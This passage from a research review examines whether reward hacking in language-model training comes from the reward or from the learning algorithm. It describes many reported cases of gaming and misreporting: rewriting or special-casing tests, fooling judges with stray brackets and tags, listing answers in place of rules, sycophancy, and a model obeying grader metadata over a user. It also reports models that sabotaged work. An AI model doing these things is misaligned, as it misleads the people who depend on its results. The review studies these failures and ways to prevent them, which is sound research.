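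Hacking earned more than honesty here, since the hacks alone passed the test more often than the clean model did. The clean model never found the exploit. But the higher reward can account for only part of the hacking. If the hacking model could have learned to solve 78 per cent of the puzzles, as the clean model did, hacking raised its score on the other 22 per cent and tied with an honest answer on the rest. On that assumption, and by the accounting in the first section, something besides the reward must explain about 60 of the 85 percentage points. The assumption has some support, because the model's honest successes fell as its hacks increased, so it was replacing honest solutions with hacks that earned the same reward.

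The type of hack is a clearer case of a tie in reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, rewrote the test in nearly every hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack during reinforcement learning alone, changed the target every time. Both methods earn full reward, so reward can't explain why the models used different ones. The models also differ in size, so o4-mini's examples may not be the only reason for the difference.

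The share of hacks among the examples mattered too. In another experiment, three smaller models were each trained on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80 per cent of the time in all three cases, and a larger share of hacks only made it start sooner. The softmax equations predict this when a hack earns more than honest attempts. The two Qwen models' hacking rates still depended on the share of hacks when training stopped. They levelled off at about 19 and 40 per cent when 5 per cent of the examples were hacks, and reached 45 to 52 per cent when 10 or 20 per cent were.

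Training can't reinforce a hack that the model never tries. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes repeated attempts to produce hacking in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers varied the hyperparameters, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per task. Although the reward had loopholes, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The researchers considered that prompt too unrealistic for their purpose and gave up on the approach.

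The earlier training can affect hacking even if it contains no examples of it. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to hack but do not demonstrate it. Hacking went up or down depending on the documents. What a model has read about its own behaviour therefore shapes its starting weights, and can affect how much it hacks before the verifier has scored anything.

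Reinforcement learning also amplifies habits unrelated to cheating. In one set of experiments, researchers trained models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data, then applied PPO, GRPO or expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best answers. The models consistently converged on one dominant output pattern from the pretraining data. Models of different sizes converged on different patterns even when trained on the same mixture. In the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, the model that wrote as Alice or Bob also kept only one of its original characters, although in that case the reward favoured that character.

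All these comparisons concern the algorithm in the broad sense, and they give developers a good reason to inspect the fine-tuning examples.

### Step size and seed

The multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues changed the update itself. Hacking rose sharply when they tripled the step size, which is especially good evidence about the algorithm because both step sizes brought the verifier's reward to within about a thousandth of the best. A developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to prefer the smaller, safer step size.

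Step size could also determine whether hacking rose or fell. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, hacking fell in all ten seeds at the three smallest step sizes and rose in all ten at the two largest. Accuracy collapsed at those two largest step sizes, to 27.5 per cent at one of them. The same reversal occurred when each problem had its own copy of the network, so shared weights were not necessary for it.

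Chance made a large difference too. At the safer setting, the ten runs in which all the problems shared a wrong answer ended with hacked shares of

$$2,\ 6,\ 6,\ 8,\ 8,\ 14,\ 17,\ 20,\ 22\ \text{and}\ 56\ \text{per cent}.$$

Half of the ten runs ended below the starting level of about 13 per cent and half ended above it. The average rose only because one run reached 56 per cent; the other nine average about 11 per cent. A single run could therefore have supported the conclusion that reinforcement learning removes hacks or the conclusion that it amplifies them.

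Seeds mattered less in the Qwen2-0.5B experiment described earlier, where the model ended up copying a hint in all five runs. This was because hacks were already the more common kind of success there.

### Answers written under one prompt and learned under another

Other researchers have changed the prompt during training or added a penalty that is not defined in terms of hacking. A sceptic could object that these interventions change the objective. One test is whether they change how the training score ranks an honest policy against a gaming one. If the ranking stays the same but training produces a different policy, the training procedure caused the difference.

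Recontextualization is a method that passes this test. It has four steps:

1. The developer names a fault that the reward may encourage by mistake, such as writing code to fit particular tests.
2. The model writes answers to prompts that discourage the fault.
3. The usual reward scores the answers, with all its flaws.
4. The update treats the answers as replies to a more permissive prompt, which may even ask for the fault.

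The softmax model from earlier shows why this could break a tie. Suppose that the permissive prompt and the discouraging one have separate scores for each answer. Let $\pi^-_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ under the discouraging prompt, and $J^-$ the average reward of answers written under it. The expected update to that answer's score under the permissive prompt is then

$$\pi^-_i\,(r_i-J^-).$$

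Say the model is honest 10 per cent of the time and hacks 10 per cent of the time under the permissive prompt, and that discouragement changes these figures to 15 and 5. Both kinds of success earn 1. Ordinary training under the permissive prompt would raise both scores by $0.10\times0.80=0.08$. Recontextualized training raises them by

$$\text{honest: } 0.15\times0.80=0.12,\qquad \text{hack: } 0.05\times0.80=0.04.$$

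The verifier gives every answer the same reward as before. Training differs only in which answers the update uses, so the change is to exploration and the update rule. The discouraging prompt does add information, because it relies on the model's own ability to distinguish hacks from other answers. The result is therefore consistent with the proof by Moya, Thornley and Lin that a verifier's rewards alone cannot identify hacks.

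*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that recontextualization kept models from learning four kinds of gaming: overfitting to evaluation criteria, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting evaluation functions, and sycophancy.

In the experiment on evaluation criteria, users asked GPT-4.1-mini for help and mentioned a crude measure of success, such as the presence of keywords. The model wrote 50 answers to each request, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one that scored best by that measure. Ordinary training increased gaming, while recontextualization reduced it below its level before training. A training prompt that asked in general terms for overfitting worked better than one that asked for the particular exploit, so a developer may not have to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

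The coding experiment gave the same model three visible tests per problem, and the first was always wrong. A correct program passes two of them, while a program that special-cases the wrong test passes all three, so a model that stayed honest gave up a third of the available score. The sycophancy experiment also rewarded gaming, because the reward for Qwen3-8B-Base combined the quality of an answer with how much it flattered the user. Recontextualization matched ordinary training on quality and reduced sycophancy, so the model earned less of the reward for flattery. It scored about 2 per cent worse than an ordinarily trained model on a test of following precise instructions.

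The objection about the objective does not undermine these results. They are evidence that a training procedure can keep a model away from behaviour that would earn more reward, but they are not cases of choosing between equally good policies.

An experiment on lying accidentally separated the effect of the training procedure from the effect of what the prompts said. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on a reward that favoured lies a detector would miss. The detector caught 70 per cent of lies. Recontextualization reduced deception, but part of the reduction came from a detail of the optimizer and not from the contrast between the prompts, which had at first seemed responsible. GRPO lets an answer affect the update only within a certain range, and the researchers later found that many of the recontextualized answers fell outside it. Randomly chosen prompts gave comparable results,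 and so did ordinary training when the researchers imitated this effect on the updates. They have since recommended a different calculation that avoids the problem.

Recontextualization did worse than ordinary training when the reward was sound. With a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies, ordinary training reduced deception by itself.

Reversing the two prompts teaches the model to game. The model writes its answers under encouragement to hack, and the update then removes the encouragement. The researchers report that this can produce a reward hacker even when every label is perfect. A correct answer can still contain reasoning about how to pass by cheating, and training reinforces that reasoning along with the answer. This result is hard to blame on the objective, because hacks were never rewarded.

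### Asking for the hack during training

*Inoculation prompting* uses the permissive prompt for both steps. During training, developers tell the model that it may, or should, exploit the loophole, and they remove this instruction before using the model. They hope the model will associate hacking with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit.

*Countdown-Code* compares this with other changes to the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions.

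| Change to the training | Hacking | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% in the final evaluation | Fell as hacking rose |
| Hacks removed from the fine-tuning examples | Near zero throughout | About 78% |
| Mild instruction not to edit the test | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Stern instruction not to edit the test | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Instruction to use the loophole, removed after training | Near 100% with the instruction, almost none without it | Fell early, then partly recovered |

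The verifier continued to reward hacks in every row. The stern instruction reduced hacking only by severely harming the model's performance, so the low hacking rate is not good evidence of how training chooses among successful answers. The model given the mild instruction also had a far lower final success rate than the model with clean examples.

Inoculation is harder to classify because the training reward ranks policies as before, but the user now asks the model to use the loophole. A model that obeys is no longer gaming by the definition used so far. The result also concerns what the model does once that instruction is removed, which training never scored. It shows that the training prompt can determine how a habit generalizes, but not whether a different procedure would have produced fewer hacks under that prompt.

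A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used synthetic documents to teach models about possible hacks, then trained them in the company's own coding environments. The models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated settings, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists inoculation prompting among three measures that prevented this wider misbehaviour. However, the models still hacked the coding tasks. The UK AI Security Institute has since followed up the work outside a company's production systems in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom).

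### Penalizing steep gradients

A penalty can also change where training ends without describing a hack or a good answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed maximizing

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their idea is that hacks often sit on narrow peaks of the reward. A judge may give full marks to a wrong answer with one odd arrangement of brackets, but not to similar answers with ordinary formatting. A penalty on steep gradients steers training towards broad peaks, where they expect the reward to be more accurate.

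The formula looks like a new objective, so the sceptic's objection seems to apply. But the gradient is zero at any point where training has fully converged, and so is the penalty. An honest policy and a hacking one that have both converged keep their original scores, and two policies that tied before still tie. The penalty changes the route. A KL penalty is different, since it continues to charge a finished policy for its distance from the starting model. (Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so the estimated penalty never vanishes completely.)

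Ackermann's team trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. A fixed rule checked the final answer in some runs, while in others a small language model was given the correct answer and graded each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test questions that the trained models answered correctly.

| Method | 0.5B model, fixed rule | 1.5B model, fixed rule | 0.5B model, language-model judge | 1.5B model, language-model judge |
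|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model ended with almost no correct answers, although the judge's scores had risen steeply. Both penalties kept the judge's scores at more reasonable levels. Gaming therefore earned more reward, and the models trained with a penalty avoided it by earning less than they could have.

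With the fixed rule, the model could not fake a correct answer, but it also received some reward for using the right format. The gradient penalty raised accuracy and slightly lowered the format score. Ackermann and colleagues regard the usual emphasis on format as a mild form of reward hacking, because the format reward is easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer.

A similar pattern appeared with a single reward on harder mathematics. Without a penalty, accuracy on the most difficult group of questions rose from 11.7 to 15.2 per cent in the first 250 updates, then slipped to 14.3 per cent by update 1,000. With the gradient penalty, it kept rising, to 16.2 per cent. No hack was involved here; the reward measured accuracy, so the penalty helped training optimize the stated objective.

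Accuracy in these experiments also varied more between seeds when the model was trained with a judge it could fool. Over three runs of the smaller model without a penalty, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points with the fixed rule and 3.8 points with the judge. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well, but the pattern makes sense if chance affects when a run finds an exploit.

Another of their experiments comes closer to holding the objective constant. They used a KL penalty but reset its reference point from time to time, so that the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original. Suppose training reached the best policy before each reset. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty would then apply again and again, and after $i$ rounds the policy would be

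$$\pi_i\propto\pi_0\,e^{\,i\,r/\beta}.$$

That is exactly the best policy for a single run with the weaker penalty $\beta/i$. If only the objective mattered, a developer could get the same result by lowering the penalty.

The researchers tested this on summaries of online posts. They trained the models against one learned reward and evaluated them with a separate, stronger reward model that stood in for human judgement. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the resets raised the share of summaries preferred to the reference from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. No strength of the ordinary penalty matched this. For the largest Qwen model they tried, with 1.5 billion parameters, the resets made no real difference, at 82.0 per cent against 82.5.

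The gradient spiked after each reset and then declined if training went on long enough. The training reward's agreement with the stronger judge improved during the decline. The path training took therefore seems to have mattered, as well as where it ended. But resets need many more updates than the explicit penalty, and longer training may account for some of the gain.

Neither version has a principled way to distinguish hacks from honest answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward might have a broad peak at a wrong answer, and that the penalty could then encourage hacking. The swapped-labels argument from the theory of verifiers implies the same limit, because gradient regularization favours honest answers only when they lie on the broader peaks. Rewriting a test file may well be a broad peak, since it works for every task and needs no delicate formatting. The proof by Ackermann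 and colleagues also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses from a list of words.

### Adding ties to preference data

Developers also train language models on pairs of answers where a person preferred one to the other. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, without a separate reward model. If people tend to choose longer answers for reasons other than their length, the model may learn to be long-winded.

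In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) used *tie training*: they added pairs of equally good answers that differ in an irrelevant attribute, such as length, and picked the winner of each pair at random. A model that relies on length will be confidently wrong on about half of these pairs, and DPO's loss penalizes confident mistakes. The attributes that matter are the same in both answers, so the extra pairs don't teach the model to ignore quality.

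In their simplest linear case, let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ the variability of the irrelevant attributes in those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ their variability in the ties. The weight on the irrelevant attributes shrinks to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its former size. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and the attributes vary five times as much in them, the factor is $0.75/(0.75+1.25)$, or 37.5 per cent.

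The method was tested on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Lobby size, building age and three other details correlated with quality in the training data but did not affect it.

| Relation between the irrelevant details and quality | Accuracy with ordinary DPO | Accuracy with ties added |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
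| Suppressed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The sceptic's objection applies to this result because adding ties changed the score. In preference learning the score is the average loss over the pairs, so adding pairs changes it even though the DPO formula stays the same. The result therefore doesn't show a choice between equally good models, although accuracy on data like the training data was the same with and without ties. Moya's group also proved that, in the linear case and for small differences between answers, the model with the lowest loss on ordinary data generally gives some weight to the irrelevant attributes. More data of the same kind cannot remove that weight. The original objective therefore favoured the shortcut, and adding ties corrected the objective.

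In the last two rows, the model trained with ties did better when the link between the irrelevant details and quality was reversed than when it was suppressed. A model that ignored those details should do about equally well on both tests. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which ranks possible ties by their expected effect and trains on the best of them, suggests a reason. Ties can push a model into relying on the irrelevant details in the opposite direction, which gives the right answer on the reversed test. However, the difference is only about four points, and the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard.

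### Rewards that carry no information

If the reward is a coin toss, there is no objective left to blame. Suppose every answer earns 1 with probability $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise, whatever it contains. The average reward is then

$$J(\pi)=\gamma\quad\text{for every policy }\pi,$$

so all policies tie, and any consistent change in the model must come from the rest of the training.

Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models became substantially more accurate at mathematics even when trained with random or incorrect rewards, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards. The *random* reward is a coin toss with $\gamma=0.5$. The *inverted* reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones, so a model that becomes more accurate earns less reward. The third uses questions where the model's most common answer is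 wrong, and rewards agreement with that answer.

The plain policy gradient cannot explain the gain from coin tosses. Because the reward is independent of the answer, the expected update is

$$\mathbb E\big[(r-\gamma)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]=\mathbb E[r-\gamma]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]=0.$$

However, GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and a rule called *clipping* stops it from reinforcing a word once the word's probability has risen by more than a set proportion, say 20 per cent. A word with a probability of 0.1 therefore gets no further push after it reaches 0.12. A word with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never applies to it. Clipping also limits how far each word's probability can fall. Lucky coin tosses can thus keep making common words more common, but clipping soon stops them from doing the same for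 rare words. Over many updates, this would tend to make the model choose its usual words increasingly often.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports part of this account. With random rewards, clipped training mainly changed the model's *entropy*, which measures how widely it spreads its choices over different words. The paper cautions that a model with low entropy can still produce poor solutions, so making a model more certain does not replace training it on a real reward.

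Researchers disagree about why greater certainty should make Qwen2.5-Math more accurate. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the surprising results to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems during pretraining. Training would then help it recall answers, and the results would not be evidence about reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* takes a similar view and locates the layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, by contrast, uses training data that appears in none of the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, and argues that contamination therefore can't explain its results.

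The dispute matters a great deal for claims about mathematical ability, but less for whether the reward or the learning algorithm is to blame. On either account, the model drew on something it already had, and a random reward cannot have selected it. The favoured habit in Qwen2.5-Math happened to produce correct answers. If a coding model usually hard-coded its answers, the same effect would make hard-coding more common.

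A random reward could therefore serve as a control. Developers who suspect that their optimizer encourages reward hacking could take a model that hard-codes some of its answers, train one copy with random rewards and another with the real verifier, and compare how often each hard-codes after training. Any consistent increase in the first copy would measure how much the update itself adds to hard-coding when hard-coding earns no extra reward.

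## Experiments that keep the training and change the reward

The best evidence that the objective causes gaming comes from the second half of the two-way test, which keeps the training fixed and changes the reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy can be gamed, so flawed rewards should be easy to find.

### A verifier that checks only the labels

In one of the clearest examples, a model reads a description of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound. It must state a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models instead list the eastbound trains by name. A verifier that checks only whether every train gets the right label accepts the list. In one case, GPT-5 wrote something that looked like a rule but named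 individual cars instead of describing them.

The alternative verifier renames every train and car before checking the answer, but leaves colours and other properties unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails because the names no longer refer to anything. An answer that passes the original check but fails this one is therefore a hack.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 updates, one with each verifier, and scored both copies out of 10 with both verifiers. In the run that rewarded correct labels, the two scores rose together until about update 250. The label score then kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

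The first model's score for real rules levelled off but did not fall, so on balance its lists replaced failures rather than honest successes. This suggests gaming earned more reward, unlike in the Countdown experiment, where hacks replaced honest solutions. Helff and colleagues did only one run with each verifier, so with another seed the model might have learned to give lists later, or not at all. No run should learn to give lists under the renaming verifier, which doesn't reward them.

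They also counted lists in the answers of finished models, using 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty.

| Model | Real rules found in the hardest 250 puzzles | Lists in the hardest 250 | Lists in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
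| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Models write lists most often where real rules are hardest to find, as we would expect if they game when doing so gets more reward. But a model can have a strong incentive to game and still not do it. Olmo 3 32B failed nearly all the hardest puzzles and never wrote a list. Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning of the same kind, wrote 13 lists.

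### Why a better optimizer leaves less to the algorithm

Before language models, the standard evidence came from simulations. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks. In one task, a policy controls a car that must merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward measures the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which keeps the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast and leaves the merging car stuck. Five of the nine rewards led to worse behaviour by the designers' standard, and in four of those the change came suddenly as the networks grew.

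Pan and colleagues kept each reward fixed and varied the network, so their experiment strictly belongs in the first half of the two-way test. The result is still evidence that the objective was at fault, because the flawed reward was higher for stopping than for merging. The small networks behaved well only because they did not find the higher-reward policy.

A short calculation shows why the choice of algorithm matters less as optimization improves. Suppose again that an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average and a hack always earns 1. If a model makes an honest attempt with probability $h$, its average reward is at most

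$$J\le 0.8h+(1-h)=1-0.2h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h\le 5(1-J).$$

A model that reaches an average reward of 0.90 can be honest at most half the time, and one that reaches 0.99 at most 5 per cent of the time. These limits hold for every optimizer, seed and set of starting weights. If honest attempts also earned 1, a model with an average reward of 0.99 could be honest anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent of the time, and better optimization would not narrow that range.

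The calculation assumes that the model can't tell which tasks it will fail. If it can, perfect optimization forces it to hack only those tasks, and something else must explain any further hacking, as it must for the weaker model in the first section's table.

Some of Pan's results look more like ties. When the researchers gave the traffic policy finer control over acceleration, the flawed reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. The flawed reward can't explain that decline, since it scored the better and worse behaviour almost the same.

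### Optimizing a learned reward too far

When answers can't be checked automatically, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the policy to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when the policy is trained too far against the reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used the choices of a six-billion-parameter model in place of human preferences and trained smaller reward models on those choices.

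They optimized against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

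where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement, so the two methods look quite different when plotted against distance. They look much more alike when plotted against the smaller reward model's score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true score. We would expect this if the errors in the reward mattered more than the method of optimizing it. Policy size also made little difference, unlike in Pan's simulations. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model to almost the same extent.

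Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trace the limit to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that learns about quality only from $M$ comparisons, and stays within a KL divergence of $K$, can improve the average true reward by at most

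$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this ceiling, whatever the algorithm.

In their experiments, the best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the data increased from 600 comparisons to 300,000. This 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 per cent. The same law fitted best-of-n sampling and an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But both methods choose among answers that the starting policy has already written, so their agreement is little evidence about any bias that gradient updates might add.

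### A flawed test suite that made little difference

Correcting a reward does not always change the policy much. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 short Python tasks. One group earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang specified the main analysis before seeing the results.

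Across five seeds, the group with the stricter tests did 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks after 400 updates, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.4 to 0.7. The differences were also small in two other model families.

Some wrong programs passed the original tests and were rewarded. In the main experiment, 8.8 per cent of the rewarded answers failed the stricter tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these failures and confirmed that 48 per cent were wrong, while most of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests. So about 4 per cent of rewarded answers were hacks in the sense used here, although they looked like honest attempts with bugs. Their share did not grow during training. On most of the worst-affected tasks, the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs.

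Listing trains is a single trick that works on every puzzle, which may explain why it spread when these wrong programs didn't. Each of Zhang's wrong programs suited one task, and on the task with the most of them, all 55 confirmed cases were different programs. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments showed the same contrast between shared and separate wrong answers. Zhang's runs were also short and the models small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the wrong programs might still spread in a longer run.

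### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Correcting one fault in a reward can also make another worse. Reward models often favour long answers, so developers subtract a penalty for length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* reports that a length correction did not reduce over-optimization in methods like DPO and may have made it worse.

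Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied the side effects of a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four seeds for each penalty.

| Measure after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
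| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the shift.

The new reward partly explains why the model became overconfident rather than acquiring some other fault. Caveats make a response longer, and the strongest penalty deducts 1.6 points for a caveat of 20 tokens. Unless the reward model adds at least that much for the caveat, the model earns a higher reward by leaving it out.

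But a model can save 34 tokens in many other ways, such as dropping examples, cutting repetition or agreeing with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty might therefore have encouraged flattery, but in the GRPO runs the measured rate of flattery did not change significantly.

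The starting model may have determined which of these possibilities occurred. Lamparth and colleagues proved that it can have this effect. They constructed four starting policies and applied the same correction to the same reward in each case. No benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers could distinguish the four cases, even if it used the true reward. Yet the best policy under the corrected reward and a KL penalty was clearly better than before in one case, better but with a new bias in another, and worse in the other two.

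The proof also shows a weakness in the two-way test. Because a KL penalty usually depends on the starting model, replacing that model changes the objective as well as the starting weights. The GRPO experiment used only one starting model and one optimizer, so it can't show which of them led training towards overconfidence. Repeating it with a different optimizer and the same starting model would isolate the optimizer's effect.

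### Different reward models from the same preferences

Developers choose the rewards discussed so far. A learned reward itself comes from a training run, and it is only one of a Rashomon set of reward models that fit the preference data about equally well.

Preference data never fully determine a reward. The usual training loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss. This is harmless because the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. Problems arise with answers unlike any in the data, which two equally accurate reward models may score very differently.

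Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models trained on the same preferences differ. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on those preferences. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. For example, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy at picking the preferred summary, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

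The reward models diverged once the researchers optimized against them. When two of the largest models each scored 64 summaries, they gave the same one the top score 43 per cent of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26 per cent if they did not. Each model also scored its top summary as a larger improvement over an average summary than other models did. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the improvement 89 per cent as large, and models with other pretraining seeds scored it 76 per cent as large. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further.

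This makes it harder to say whether the objective or the algorithm causes the gaming. Suppose a policy exploits an error that appears only in reward models from one pretraining seed. The policy games because its objective contains the error, but the error is there because of chance in an earlier training run. The seed counts as part of the objective when we study how the policy was trained, and as part of the algorithm, in the broad sense, when we study how the reward model was trained.

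Averaging several reward models should cancel the errors that depend on the seed, and it partly does. A separate, larger reward model compared the best of 64 summaries with the starting policy's own.

| Reward used to pick the summary | Share preferred to the starting policy's |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

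*UMM-RM (2025)* describes designs that need less compute, such as several scoring heads on one shared network. Judging by Eisenstein's evidence, these heads would probably cancel fewer of each other's errors than separately pretrained models would, because they share their pretraining.

Averaging cannot remove errors that the reward models share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against the average of five reward models, about half of its answers became lists. Summaries doubled in length, but a reward for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers.

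The reward models' shared preference for lists is hard to explain by the preference data. Only about 8 per cent of the answers in the data were lists, and the figure was much the same for preferred and rejected answers, so the labels should have produced little preference for lists. All five models had the same architecture and the same kind of training, so a shared inductive bias is a plausible cause. Their preference for length does have a source in the data, because people preferred slightly longer summaries, but training greatly exaggerated that preference.

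### What a successful correction does not prove

A better reward may remove gaming just by breaking a tie between honest and gaming policies, so its success doesn't show that the old reward required gaming. In Moya and colleagues' copying experiment, for example, the verifier had rewarded correct answers as highly as copies, and penalizing the copies almost eliminated them.

Researchers can distinguish the two cases by using the old reward to score the honest policy that the better reward produced. If it scores as well as the gaming policy, the old reward did not favor gaming over honesty, and something else in the training led to gaming. If it scores lower, the old reward favored gaming over the honest policy found in this run. Helff and colleagues recorded both scores in both runs, so their experiment allows this comparison. A lower score would be less conclusive, because more training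 might have raised the honest policy's score to match the gaming policy's.

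## Measurements on frontier models

Nobody outside the large developers can retrain a frontier model with a different reward or optimizer, so outsiders have to test existing models. Reward-seeking is hard to detect this way because a reward-seeking model behaves like one that serves its users whenever the grader rewards what users want. Researchers therefore have to test cases where what the grader rewards conflicts with what users want.

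The simplest way is to describe the grader in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a *checkpoint* of OpenAI's o3, a copy saved partway through training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

But capable models can recognize this kind of test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward it for doing so. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. Siding with the user is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't a reward-seeker.

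### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues avoid the problem by changing what the model believes about its grader before the test begins. They fine-tune it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company style guides, that all take some false claim for granted. ("Belief" here means only information that the model can recall and that affects its answers.)

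They make two copies of the same checkpoint. One learns that OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on it, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If $R$ is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

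$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader wants comprehensions, users want loops})-R(\text{grader wants loops, users want comprehensions}).$$

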